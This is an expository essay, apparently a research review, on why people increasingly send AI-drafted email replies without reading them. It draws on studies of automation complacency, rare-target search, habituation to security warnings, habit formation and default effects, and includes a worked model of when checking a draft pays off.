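A reader can compare a false statement with what they know. If a draft says the meeting is on Tuesday, a reader who remembers that it is on Wednesday may notice the error without looking for it. But to notice that a draft has left out the meeting, the reader has to work out what the reply should contain, and much of the appeal of a draft is that it saves them that work.

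O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, make the same point about AI-drafted notes of medical visits, in which omissions are also common. They cite figures showing that 1.47 percent of sentences in the notes contained invented information, while 3.45 percent of sentences in the transcripts contained information that the notes wrongly left out. Of the inventions, 44 percent were rated capable of causing major harm, compared with 16.7 percent of the omissions.

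Human review can work well on other kinds of error. O'Kane and colleagues also report that it cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Speech recognition often gets a word wrong, and the mistake can be obvious from the context. One system changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes, an error that a dentist reading the note would have a fair chance of catching.

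The best evidence that people overlook what a machine leaves out comes from breast screening. Sánchez describes a study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. The study was small and included an unusually high share of AI errors, but unlike Biro's, it included a comparison without AI.

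Unlike screening software or a cockpit aid, an email draft isn't supposed to flag problems. But a draft that looks polished and complete may also give the impression that nothing is missing.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, a 2025 Stanford study by Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, compared 132 drafts that clinicians had used with 1,438 that they had discarded. A language model identified 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft. Clinicians seem to have been good at avoiding drafts with obvious defects, such as the wrong patient's name, a lack of empathy or an unanswered question.

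The drafts that clinicians used were slightly more likely to have a few subtler problems, including failing to direct the patient to more urgent care and leaving out instructions on when to seek help. The researchers had expected this pattern. They argue that to catch such omissions, a busy clinician must go beyond the patient's question and run through a mental checklist. But the differences were about one percentage point or less, or at most one or two of the 132 drafts. The model's labels also exactly matched a physician's in only half of the 100 messages the physician checked. The researchers counted errors in the drafts, not in the replies patients received, so clinicians may have added the missing instructions before sending.

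Biro's experiment doesn't settle the question either, because physicians missed the ketoacidosis more often than the other faults by only about two people in 20. Visible faults can also get through. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes a newsroom where people used AI to turn journalism into short video reels. An editor found 15 major errors and 19 minor ones in the results. The AI tool had introduced 11 of the major errors and 15 of the minor ones, which were most often bizarre or awkward phrases. The creators had accepted these scripts and performed them on camera, so they had at least said the awkward phrases aloud.

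### Ordinary email

No published experiment seems to have planted errors in drafts of ordinary email and counted how many senders corrected them. In the nearest equivalent, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI output for five other office writing tasks, such as tidying up the minutes of a city council meeting or summarising a news article. For each task, participants saw the AI's plan and then a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. The plan for the minutes, for example, left out an essential step.

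The experiment tested ways of making people think harder about a plan, so every participant worked with AI. They could also earn a bonus for high-quality feedback, which gave them an incentive to look for problems. People answering their own email at the end of the day would not have that incentive.

*Content-Driven Local Response* comes closer to what happens when someone accepts a suggested reply, although it didn't plant any faults. Participants answered emails on their phones, using a briefing on what each answer should convey. They wrote some replies without help, some with suggested sentences and some with whole drafts. The researchers checked whether each reply left out a key point of the briefing. The study therefore measures errors of omission by people who had the missing information, and it includes an unaided condition, which Biro and colleagues didn't have.

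People left out a key point in 13 percent of the replies they wrote by hand, 18 percent of those they wrote with whole drafts and 23 percent of those they wrote with suggested sentences. The difference between whole drafts and writing by hand was not statistically significant after accounting for how people used the software. Whether the person had given the software an instruction mattered more. Participants could type one before generating a reply, and usually did. In 83 cases they generated a full reply from the incoming email alone, and 49 percent of those replies lacked a key point when sent.

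Those 83 replies resemble one-click replies more than anything else in the study. The software had the incoming email but not the briefing, so senders had to notice what was missing from the draft and add it. In about half the cases, senders failed to do this. However, participants chose whether to type an instruction. Those who skipped it may have been in a hurry or indifferent to the briefing, and they might have left out the same points when writing by hand.

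Many participants noticed when a draft was inadequate. With the whole-draft tool, they rejected the first result and asked for another about half the time when they had given no instruction, compared with 22.9 percent of the time when they had typed one. Some then began typing instructions. One complained of trouble getting the software to acknowledge that a price of $200 was acceptable, so that participant must have read the draft.

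When people accepted a whole draft, they sent it without further editing 77.8 percent of the time. These replies contained about half as many spelling and grammar errors per character as the ones people typed themselves, so someone who skimmed them for mistakes would have found little to fix. The participants were also answering for an imaginary person. Someone who was going to pay the $200 might have noticed sooner that the reply didn't mention it.

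## Why a reliable assistant is checked less

In Biro and colleagues' simulation, four of the 18 drafts were faulty. An email assistant that got more than a fifth of its drafts wrong would probably lose its users, so the drafts people see at work are presumably better. People should send fewer mistakes overall with a better assistant, but research on other kinds of automation suggests that they also catch a smaller share of the mistakes it does make.

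Psychologists have two main explanations for why people check a reliable assistant less. The first is that checking competes with other work for attention, and people turn to that work when a machine is consistently right. The second is that people choose whether to check by weighing the effort against the trouble it is likely to save them, and a good record makes checking seem like a waste of time.

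The explanations overlap, because the attention a check takes is one reason people might skip it. But they lead to different predictions about which faulty drafts get sent. If attention is the problem, tired or busy senders will miss faults even in messages they care about. If people are choosing when to check, faults will get through mainly in messages that seem unimportant.

### Checking competes with other work

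In a typical laboratory test of complacency, participants steer a simulated aircraft by hand while an automated system monitors the engine gauges and handles any faults. The system occasionally misses a fault, and the researchers count how many of these failures the participants notice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed such studies, along with studies of automation bias, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

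The steering goes wrong within seconds if the participant neglects it. The gauges rarely need attention, so looking away from them usually does no harm. A participant can end up ignoring them without deciding to.

Professionals also miss more problems when they rely on automation. In one study that Parasuraman and Manzey discuss, pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with an automated alerting system than when they monitored the engines themselves. In another, experienced air traffic controllers used a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When it failed near the end of the simulation, considerably fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they had worked without the device. Practice alone doesn't seem to prevent this. Varying the system's reliability over time reduces the problem sharply, which suggests that both consistent and high reliability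 make people less watchful.

Having the right information close by may not help much. The students in Skitka's flight experiment had instruments they knew to be reliable but still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions.

Parasuraman and Manzey describe three ways this can happen. People may not look at the other information, they may look at it without taking it in, or they may see that it contradicts the machine and discount it. A sender who accepts "Tuesday works for me" may never have opened the calendar, may have opened it and glanced at the wrong week, or may have seen a meeting on Tuesday and assumed the software knew it had been cancelled. A log of which windows the sender opened would detect only the first.

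People may also be poor judges of how they will behave. In an experiment with pilots, everyone who received a false automated alert telling them to shut down an engine did so. The same pilots insisted in interviews that they wouldn't shut down an engine in response to such an alert, and would only reduce its power to idle. I would be similarly cautious about

 a sender's assurance that they always read a draft before sending it.

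Unlike a pilot, who can neglect a gauge indefinitely, someone sending an email has to press a button, which brings their attention back to the message at least briefly. But the press takes a fraction of a second, and a ringing phone or a full inbox is still more urgent than checking a draft that looks finished.

### Rare faults are easy to miss

Baggage screeners and radiologists look for things that are usually absent. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes how people miss a larger share of targets as the targets become rarer. In experiments that changed only how often the target appeared, miss rates rose from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent, and sometimes higher.

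According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to the effect, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners. These figures don't isolate the effect of rarity, since a weapon in a packed suitcase would be hard to see even if weapons were common.

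Caruso and colleagues explain that people mainly change how much evidence they need before they report a target. People don't seem to lose the ability to tell a target from its surroundings. In a leading theory, they also change how long they search before giving up. A sender might similarly assume that an odd-looking date is probably right, or stop reading after the second paragraph.

Boredom may explain much of why people check a reliable assistant less. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of displays for some participants and 50 percent for others. After one in four displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. People missed the T more often when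 it was rare, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference.

Participants whose minds wandered were less accurate, and they also took longer over displays without a T. Reading time is therefore an even weaker sign of review than it seems. A sender who keeps a draft open for a minute may have spent most of it thinking about something else.

Rarity is less certain to have the same effect in email. Participants in these experiments knew exactly what to look for, while a sender reads for meaning and could face any kind of mistake. Caruso and colleagues cite recent studies of road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they learned how accurate their answers were. Senders seldom get such feedback, which might protect them. But Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback and still found the effect, and a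 sender may take a recipient's silence as confirmation that the draft was fine.

Even if the effect does carry over, better drafts can still reduce the number of errors sent. If an assistant improves from one faulty draft in ten to one in fifty, and its users go from missing 10 percent of the faults to missing 40 percent, the share of replies sent with a fault falls from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. That is a 20 percent reduction in faulty replies, from an 80 percent reduction in faulty drafts.

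### Checking as a choice

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people rarely choose a suggested reply for an important email to their boss. They argue that accepting wrong AI answers is a strategic choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. People weigh the time and effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right, and accept the AI's answer if the benefit seems too small.

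The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four possibilities. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80 percent of the time. Participants could follow the suggestion or work out the answer themselves.

Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when the mazes were harder, as the theory predicts, because tracing a path through a large maze takes more effort. Highlighting the AI's path helped in the largest mazes, where it saved the most work, but made no clear difference in the smaller ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than a suggestion alone. In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue wherever the AI had gone through a wall, and the 15 people who saw this accepted none of the wrong suggestions on average.

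In a study of 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. Each participant earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. This result is hard to explain if people simply can't help overrelying on suggestions.

These results support the idea that people check less when checking takes a lot of effort or the reward is small. They don't directly show that people check less when the AI is more reliable, because the researchers kept its accuracy roughly constant. The idea does imply this, since a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes for people to catch.

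Solving mazes is also very different from writing letters. Welzel and Vincent (2026) note in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* that most earlier studies of overreliance used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers. They also cite a study in which people relied less on AI as writing tasks became more complex, the opposite of what happened with mazes. Perhaps the AI's text was visibly worse on the complex tasks, so people could reject it with little effort.

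A sender also may not know what is at stake until they have checked. More of Biro's physicians missed the child's ketoacidosis than missed any other fault, although it was potentially fatal. If they had read more carefully when the stakes were higher, they should have done best on this case. But the draft made it look like an ordinary stomach virus, and a physician who believed that had little reason to spend longer on it.

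In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. A sender with a good reason to be careful may therefore catch more errors than one without, but still miss some because they are rare.

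### When a check pays for itself

The cost-benefit account is easier to examine with numbers. Let *q* be the chance that checking a draft finds a mistake, *L* the loss that finding it prevents, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays on average when

$$qL > c$$

As a made-up example, suppose a check takes 10 seconds, and a mistake that gets through takes 30 minutes of apologies and rearranged plans to fix. The break-even value of *q* is 10 seconds divided by 1,800 seconds, or 1/180. Checking is worthwhile if it finds a mistake more than once in 180 drafts.

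If 2 percent of drafts are faulty and a check catches 70 percent of the faults, *q* is 1.4 percent, well above the break-even point of about 0.56 percent. Each check takes 10 seconds and saves an average of 25, so the user should keep checking.

The user doesn't know these figures, however, and has to estimate *q* from experience. Imagine someone who starts with no idea what *q* is and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After *n* checks that find nothing, their estimate is

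$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

This person begins by expecting a mistake in every second draft. After 10 clean checks, their estimate is 1 in 12, and after 100 it is 1 in 102. After 178 it reaches 1 in 180, when checking is only just worth the effort. One more clean check takes the estimate below that, and they stop checking. At ten drafts a day, this takes less than four weeks.

Most users in this example would find a mistake before then, but some would not. The chance of 179 clean checks in a row is

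$$(1-0.014)^{179} \approx 0.08$$

So about 8 percent of users stop checking because they happen to have found no mistakes, even though checking would still have been worthwhile. Another 1.6 percent find exactly one mistake, which only delays their decision, and stop after 359 checks.

The outcome is worse for people who check badly. If the same 10 seconds catch only 35 percent of faults, *q* is 0.7 percent. Checking is still worthwhile, saving between 12 and 13 seconds on average, but at least 28 percent of these users stop after 179 clean checks. They take their clean record as evidence that the drafts are good, but it is partly due to faults they missed. By the time they stop, they have sent more than two faulty replies on average.

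Skimming can be reasonable. If it catches half as many faults but takes half as long, the break-even point moves to 1 in 360, and only about 8 percent of users stop checking after a run of checks that find no faults. The danger is spending the full 10 seconds on a draft without really reading it, as people do when their minds wander.

Prior trust also affects how soon people stop checking. A user with a uniform prior starts out very suspicious. Someone who starts as if they had already seen 98 clean checks, perhaps because a colleague recommended the product, expects a mistake in one draft in 100. They need only 81 clean checks of their own before they stop, and 32 percent of careful users who start this way will stop without having found a mistake.

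Nobody calculates like this while answering email, and people can stop checking out of habit or because a ready-made option is appealing, without estimating anything. The imagined user also ignores that each check helps show whether future checks are worthwhile. A more farsighted person would keep checking a little longer, but would still stop eventually if they cared less about next year's email than today's.

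### Why people who stop tend not to start again

Each draft a user checks gives them some evidence of how good the drafts are. Once they stop checking, they get no more evidence, so their estimate stays at 1 in 181 whether the true rate is zero or one in ten.

Too much trust in the assistant's drafts is harder to correct than too little. People who underestimate the drafts keep checking them, find few mistakes and gradually relax. But those who trust them too much stop checking, so they discover mistakes only if a recipient complains or they happen to reread an old message.

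In the example, a complaint that arrives just after the user stops checking doubles their estimate to about 1.1 percent. That is above the break-even point, so they start checking again and need another 179 clean checks before they stop. Real users may react similarly. Parasuraman and Manzey describe how people's trust in an automated system drops after its first failure and then recovers slowly.

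Suppose the user counts every reply that draws no complaint as a check that found no error. After about 180 such replies, a single complaint no longer raises the user's estimate of the error rate enough to make checking worthwhile. The user apologises, puts the mistake down to bad luck and goes on sending drafts unread. But a lack of complaints doesn't show that the replies were correct, because recipients often miss errors or sort them out themselves.

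### Is it rational to check less?

Someone who checks a reliable assistant less may be using their time well. If a wrong "Sounds good" leads at worst to a one-minute clarification, a 10-second check saves time only if it finds a mistake in more than one draft in six, and hardly anyone would keep using an assistant that was wrong that often. If only 0.2 percent of drafts are faulty, a check that catches 70 percent of faults prevents an average loss of two and a half seconds per draft, even if each fault wastes half an hour. That is less time than the check takes, so a user is right to skip it.

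Relying on an AI can also be better than checking it, since people make mistakes too. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that when an AI is more accurate than people, someone who accepts all its suggestions will probably do about as well as someone who evaluates them. Checking less is therefore complacent only when the AI's errors and their consequences warrant more checking.

People aren't necessarily good at judging when to rely on an assistant. Welzel and Vincent cite research finding that people working with AI often do worse than the AI alone, because they follow its recommendations even when their own judgement would have served them better. This suggests that their reliance isn't a well-calculated choice.

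Even a sender who calculates perfectly will check too little if the mistakes mostly waste someone else's time. Suppose a wrong date wastes 5 minutes of the sender's time and 25 minutes of the client's, because the client turns up on the wrong day. With the 2 percent fault rate, a careful 10-second check saves the sender only about 4 seconds on average, but saves the two of them about 25 seconds in total. The sender is better off not checking, unless they value a minute of the client's time at more than about 28 percent of a minute of their own.

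Most people probably care that much about a client or a friend, and they may also worry about their reputation. They may not care as much about a stranger who writes to a customer service address. The imbalance is much greater in medicine, where a faulty reply may harm the patient's health but only lead to an awkward conversation for the physician.

The argument from rationality also depends on people learning how often the drafts are wrong, but they will hear about some errors more than others. A client who receives two different dates for the same meeting will probably write back, but a neighbour who never received the warning about the cat's medicine doesn't know anything is missing. A sender who relies on complaints could become good at checking dates without learning that their drafts leave things out.

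Senders never find out about some of the harm their replies do, so a bad reply can look the same to them as a good one. A customer put off by a cold reply may buy from someone else, and a patient wrongly reassured by a reply may end up at a different hospital.

Finally, a user's decision to stop checking may be right at first and wrong six months later. The company may change the underlying model or connect the software to more of the user's files. A user who once confirmed lunches may now be confirming contract terms. Updates often improve drafts, but if the share of faulty ones rises from 0.2 to 2 percent, someone who has stopped reading them won't notice.

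Occasional spot checks would reveal a rise in faulty drafts, but slowly. A user who gets ten drafts a day and reads one in twenty makes one check every two working days. If the share of faulty drafts jumps to 10 percent and each check catches 70 percent of faults, the user will need about 14 checks on average to find the first faulty draft. That will take nearly six weeks, during which more than 25 faulty replies will have gone out.

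## How accepting becomes a habit

The users in the worked example stopped checking drafts because enough clean checks had lowered their estimate of the error rate. Three other processes could lead senders to stop reading drafts without estimating how good they are. People may stop noticing something they see many times a day (habituation), come to tap a button automatically whenever it appears (habit), or leave a text as it is because it's already there (the default effect).

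Why people stop reading the drafts affects what would get them to start again. Someone who trusts the drafts too much should read more carefully after learning that they have got worse, but someone who accepts them out of habit could believe this and still send them unread.

Most of the evidence comes from studies of security warnings, consent dialogs and healthy eating, so it can show how these processes work but not how common they are among people answering email.

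### Habituation to warnings

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) treats habituation and habit as very different things. Habituation is an involuntary loss of attention that occurs even in single-celled organisms and requires no action, while habit is a learned link between a cue and an act. A person can habituate to the small print under a draft without ever pressing anything, and can press a button out of habit while looking straight at it.

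Habituation can begin quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, and kept falling after that. People habituated less to "polymorphic" warnings, which changed their appearance.

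Vance and colleagues then followed 15 people over five days. Each day the participants lay in a scanner and looked at 260 images for three seconds each, rating how severe the warnings among them were. Twenty of the warnings looked the same every time, and another twenty changed between showings, for example by turning red or jiggling. The researchers also included ordinary software screens, some new each day, to separate habituation from tiredness.

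An eye tracker counted how many times each participant's gaze rested on an image. The average fell from 9.1 times on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, a 19 percent drop. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. It declined more slowly for the changing warnings, although these didn't produce a bigger overnight recovery.

People don't see 160 security warnings a day in ordinary life, and they can look less at a warning without ignoring it. The researchers therefore ran a three-week field experiment in which 102 students installed and ranked three phone apps every weekday from an app store built for the study. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Four permissions were off limits, including deleting the user's photos and charging purchases to their credit card. The students had to pass a quiz on these four before they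 started, and were told that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many apps that requested any of the forbidden permissions.

At first the students rejected 87 percent of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who saw the same list design every time rejected 55 percent, while those who saw a changing design rejected 76 percent.

The researchers' statistical model gives an idea of the pace. With the unchanging design, the odds that a student would reject a risky app after seeing *n* warnings were roughly

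$$\text{odds}(n) = \text{odds}(0) \times e^{-0.027n}$$

At that rate the odds halve after about 26 warnings, or five to six days at the students' average of 4.74 warnings a day. With the changing design they halve after about 58 warnings, or 12 days. The odds of rejection were also an estimated 2.2 times higher when a risky warning came after a break of a day or more, but this figure is imprecise and reached statistical significance only in a one-sided test.

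These students may have had reasons besides inattention for accepting more risky apps. Nothing bad happened to those who installed one, so they could reasonably have concluded that the apps were harmless. Rejecting an app also meant picking another, and they may have grown tired of the extra work. But the students who saw the changing design had the same experience of the apps and the same extra work, and their rejections fell by only 11 points, compared with 32 for the first group. The warning's appearance must explain the difference. The changing design probably held students' attention, though an animation might also have made the warning seem more serious.

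Changing a warning's appearance therefore seems to slow the loss of attention. It is less clear whether it can regain the attention of people who have already stopped noticing the warning, because in both of Vance and colleagues' experiments, the warnings that varied did so from the start.

### What people might stop noticing in a draft

Two differences suggest that people will habituate less to drafts than to warnings. People often want the draft, whereas a warning interrupts them on the way to something else. A draft's wording is also new each time, so the brain has less to recognise.

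However, the words in the field experiment changed too. The unchanging design always looked the same but listed different permissions for each app, and by the third week students were missing or disregarding "Delete your photos" almost half the time. Vance and colleagues also describe an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its message changed. Only 14 percent noticed the change immediately. People could miss a new promise in a similar way if the draft always appears in the same box, with the same greeting and the same thanks.

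Habituation should be strongest for the parts that never change, such as a notice that AI can make mistakes. People may be more likely to keep noticing Superhuman's alert about an unfilled placeholder, because it appears only when something is missing. Claude's requests for approval before each email are closer to the warnings in these studies. Someone who sends ten emails a day with the requests turned on would see as many requests in about seven working days as the students saw warnings in three weeks. But unlike a phone permission, an approval request is about a message the user has just asked for, so they may be curious to see how it turned out.

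People may also bring habits learned elsewhere to a product they have never used. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) describes a field experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool each saw one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. Polite requests and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent. The more a dialog resembled an end-user licence agreement, the long terms that people click through when installing software, the more likely they were to accept it.

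The researchers suggest that people had learned to accept blindly from years of dialogs that offered no real choice. They can't tell from their data whether anyone read the text, and some users may have been happy with the terms. But a careful decision about the terms shouldn't depend much on whether the dialog looks like a licence agreement, and these people had gone looking for a privacy tool.

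In email, the older habit of pressing Send at the end of a message may matter more. For decades, people have usually pressed it straight after writing the message, when they already knew what it said, so not rereading did little harm. When software writes the draft, a person who presses Send out of the same habit sends a message that nobody has read.

### From repeated tap to habit

Habits form when people repeat an act in the same situation until the situation sets off the act without much thought. *Improving Computer-System Security with Polymorphic Warning Dialogs and Security-Conditioning Applications* (Villamarín Salomón, 2009) explains careless clicking this way. The cue is a dialog that always looks the same. Clicking the usual option gets people what they wanted, so they are more likely to click it next time. They rarely suffer for it, because most attachments aren't infected.

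A one-click reply has all of these features. The draft appears in a familiar place, the tap is the same for every message, and the reward of finishing with the email is immediate. People may not notice a mistake for days, if they ever do.

The best-known measurements of how long this takes come from Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*. They asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to choose something healthy to do every day after a fixed cue, such as eating a piece of fruit with lunch. For 84 days, the volunteers rated how far they agreed with statements like "I do without thinking". The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 42 and fitted a curve for each person:

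$$y = a - b\,e^{-cx}$$

Here *y* is the automaticity score on day *x*, *a* is the level at which the score flattens out, *b* is how far below that level the person started, and *c* is how quickly they approached it. Each day adds less than the one before.

People took between 18 and 254 days to reach 95 percent of their final level. The average was 66 days, according to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society. Based on the curve, someone who starts near zero, as most of the volunteers did, gets halfway to their final level in less than a quarter of the time they take to reach 95 percent, or about 15 days for a person who takes 66.

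These figures are uncertain. The curve fit the data well for only 39 of the 82 people who provided enough data, and eight of the others showed no increase in automaticity. The longest times are projections, because the study ended after 84 days. The scores also depended on people noticing how automatic their own behaviour had become, which The Psychologist calls a serious shortcoming.

It's also unclear whether to count days or repetitions. The volunteers acted once a day, so the two were the same for them, but someone who accepts ten drafts a day reaches 66 repetitions in seven working days. If days matter instead, the same person needs more than nine weeks, or about 13 if weekends don't count. The users in the worked example took just under four weeks to stop checking. The length of time someone used an assistant before they stopped reading is therefore weak evidence of whether habit or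 trust was responsible.

Other differences from the study by Lally and colleagues could make accepting a suggested reply either more or less likely to become automatic. They cite earlier work suggesting that simple acts become more automatic than complex ones, and tapping a reply is very simple. However, their volunteers were trying to form a habit and chose a cue that occurred once a day. An email user sees a different message each time, and some messages are strange or upsetting enough to break the routine.

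A product's layout affects what can become automatic. Smart Reply's users had to choose among three answers. Their preference for the first isn't evidence of habit, because the software's ranking helped decide which answer came first. A single finished draft with a button beneath it removes the choice among answers, so the user can learn one movement that works for every message.

Reading drafts can become a habit too. Someone who opens the client's original email beside every draft for the first two months may start doing so automatically, and could continue long after the drafts have proved more reliable. Lally and colleagues found that missing a single day made no real difference to the volunteers' progress. By the same logic, a single exception shouldn't undo a habit of reading drafts or of accepting them unread.

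### Moving the buttons

If a fixed layout is the cue, changing it should interrupt the habit. Villamarín Salomón tried this in an email program. When people clicked a risky attachment, the program asked questions about the message and listed the answers in random order. The option to open the attachment stayed inactive for a few seconds.

Thirteen people played an office worker going through an inbox of ten emails, each with a Word document attached. They needed two of the documents for the job, and the other eight were suspicious. Participants opened 79 percent of the suspicious attachments with the program's ordinary dialogs, but 52 percent of a similar set with the new ones. With the new dialogs, they still opened almost all of the documents they needed and took no longer overall.

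This improvement may not be due only to moving the options around, because the new dialogs also explained why an attachment might be dangerous, which the ordinary ones did not. Everyone used the ordinary dialogs first, so they had also practiced by the time they saw the new ones. And the experiment kept only people who had opened at least half of the suspicious attachments in the first round. Some of them had probably been unusually careless that day and would have done better the second time anyway.

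The improvement may have another explanation, because participants opened the first three suspicious attachments at about the usual rate and only then became more selective. Villamarín Salomón thinks they had discovered how much effort it now took to open one. If so, the dialogs worked partly by making the careless option more trouble rather than by breaking a habit.

### When the draft is the default

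The default effect doesn't require repetition, so it can influence someone the first time they see a draft. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with about 74,000 participants and found that, on average, making an option the default increased people's choice of it by 0.68 standard deviations. If half of people chose an option when they had to opt in, an effect of that size would mean about 77 percent kept it when they had to opt out. The results varied a lot. Several studies found no significant effect, and in two, people chose the option less often when it was the default.

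Defaults may work for three reasons. Staying with the default takes less effort. People may also read it as a recommendation from whoever set it. And it can become the reference point they judge the alternatives against, so switching feels like giving something up. Defaults were more effective in studies where they seemed to work as a recommendation or a reference point.

All three reasons could apply to a draft. Rewriting it takes work, and its confident wording may suggest that a sensible person would answer this way. The draft may also change which edits seem necessary. A sender who would never have thought of offering a discount might hesitate to delete the offer once it is on the screen.

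Not every suggested reply is a default. When Gmail shows a suggestion, the default is to send no reply, since nothing goes out if the user does nothing. The default effect therefore can't explain why someone taps a suggestion, although the low effort of tapping may.

A draft already in the reply box is closer to a default. The user still has to decide to reply, but the draft's wording will then go out unless they change it. In Epic's medical record software, the draft becomes this kind of default only after a clinician clicks "Start with Draft".

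With automatic sending, a message goes out by default. In Claude's Auto mode, for example, a reply that the user has asked for can go out unless someone intervenes. A person who would never tap Send on an unread draft may still let one go out, because doing so takes no action.

Defaults also differ from options that are only prominent. In *Cookie Disclaimers*, Berens, Dietmann and colleagues (2022) found no significant difference in people's choices when a cookie banner highlighted "accept" beside an equally accessible "reject" button. A brightly coloured Send button may therefore matter less than how much work the alternatives take. The comparison isn't exact, since rejecting cookies takes one click and rewriting an email takes several minutes.

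### Telling habit from trust

From the outside, a sender who trusts the drafts looks the same as one who taps out of habit. Both send messages quickly and miss mistakes. They should differ in how they react to two kinds of change:

| Why the sender isn't reading | After learning that the drafts have got worse | After the layout changes |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the drafts | Reads more | Little change |
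| Habit | Little change | Reads more |
| Habituation | Little change | Reads more |
| Default wording | Little change | Little change |

Trust depends on what the sender believes about the software, so moving a button should not change it. A habit should persist when accuracy falls because its cue stays the same. This test can't separate habit from habituation, which should react to the changes in much the same way. The last row is less certain, because people who treat a draft as a recommendation should follow it less once they know it is unreliable.

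An experiment would need to let people use an assistant for some weeks, then tell one randomly chosen group that it now makes more mistakes and move the buttons for another group. It should measure how many planted mistakes people correct, not just how many drafts they accept, because people who hear that the drafts have got worse might use fewer of them and still not read the ones they use.

Even a well-run study that moves the reply button could mislead. A redesign may make people think the software is new, which would affect their trust. The button's position can also matter to people who have no habit of clicking it. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) describes field experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site, in which the position of a cookie notice affected how people interacted with it. A study of reply buttons would therefore need to show both layouts to new users as well.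 If moving the button affected new and long-standing users equally, habit would be a poor explanation.

For security warnings, Vance and colleagues' field experiment comes close to the layout half of the test and suggests that attention to the design matters. It also provides a hint about the other half. After three weeks, the students still rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.03 out of 7 on average, even though those with the unchanging design had been accepting almost half of them. We would expect this if their behaviour no longer followed their beliefs, but they may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

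The experiments on suggested replies by Fu, Biro and their colleagues didn't include either half. Wenker (2023), in *Who Wrote this?*, came closer by accident. In this study, 346 employees of two German companies each answered 12 work emails by choosing one of three short suggestions or writing their own reply. Wenker reshuffled the suggestions for everyone so that their position wouldn't influence the choice. This meant nobody could learn to tap the same spot for the same kind of answer, but the study had no fixed-order group for comparison.

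The employees still accepted 92.1 percent of the suggestions that people had written and 87.4 percent of those that Google's software had generated. High acceptance evidently doesn't require a habit of tapping one place. It is also weak evidence of trust, because the employees worked through only 12 emails in one session, and most of the suggestions may have been suitable.

Wenker gave a third group the same AI suggestions but only a few seconds to answer each email. This group's acceptance rate was lower, at 83.0 percent, though it should have been higher if time pressure made people accept suggestions by default. The drop was largest for emails that the suggestions fitted poorly. For one that asked two questions, acceptance fell from 69.6 to 54.0 percent, as more people typed their own answer. The participants were clearly still reading something, but they had been told to read carefully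 and hadn't spent months using the tool.

Wenker couldn't test for complacency or automation bias directly, because the companies' works councils objected to questions that might touch on individual performance. Some participants raised the subject anyway. One listed as a benefit that "you don't have to read the emails quite so carefully". The comment refers to the incoming email, which a sender would have to check to notice that the reply had left something out. The participant may have trusted the suggestions or may have been glad of the shortcut.

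Hospitals have come closest to testing what happens when the quality of drafts changes, but they improved the drafts rather than making them worse, and they measured whether staff used the drafts, not whether they read them. In New York, use rose after the software received better instructions, which suggests that staff were judging what they saw. In Afshar and colleagues' deployment, new instructions left use unchanged. Staff may have been accepting or ignoring drafts out of habit, or the improvement may have been too small to change their decisions.

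## What happens to review over months of use

No published study seems to have followed the same people for months to see whether they keep checking suggested replies. To test this, researchers would need to plant mistakes in the suggested replies in the first week and again in, say, the sixth month, and compare how many the participants caught each time.

Hospitals come closest to having data on how review changes over months, since their record systems log what clinicians do with each draft, but researchers have mostly used that data to answer other questions. Guo and colleagues found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Most used simulated or anonymised messages, and the common measures were how much clinicians changed a draft and how long the final message was. Both measures could stay the same while a clinician missed more and more mistakes.

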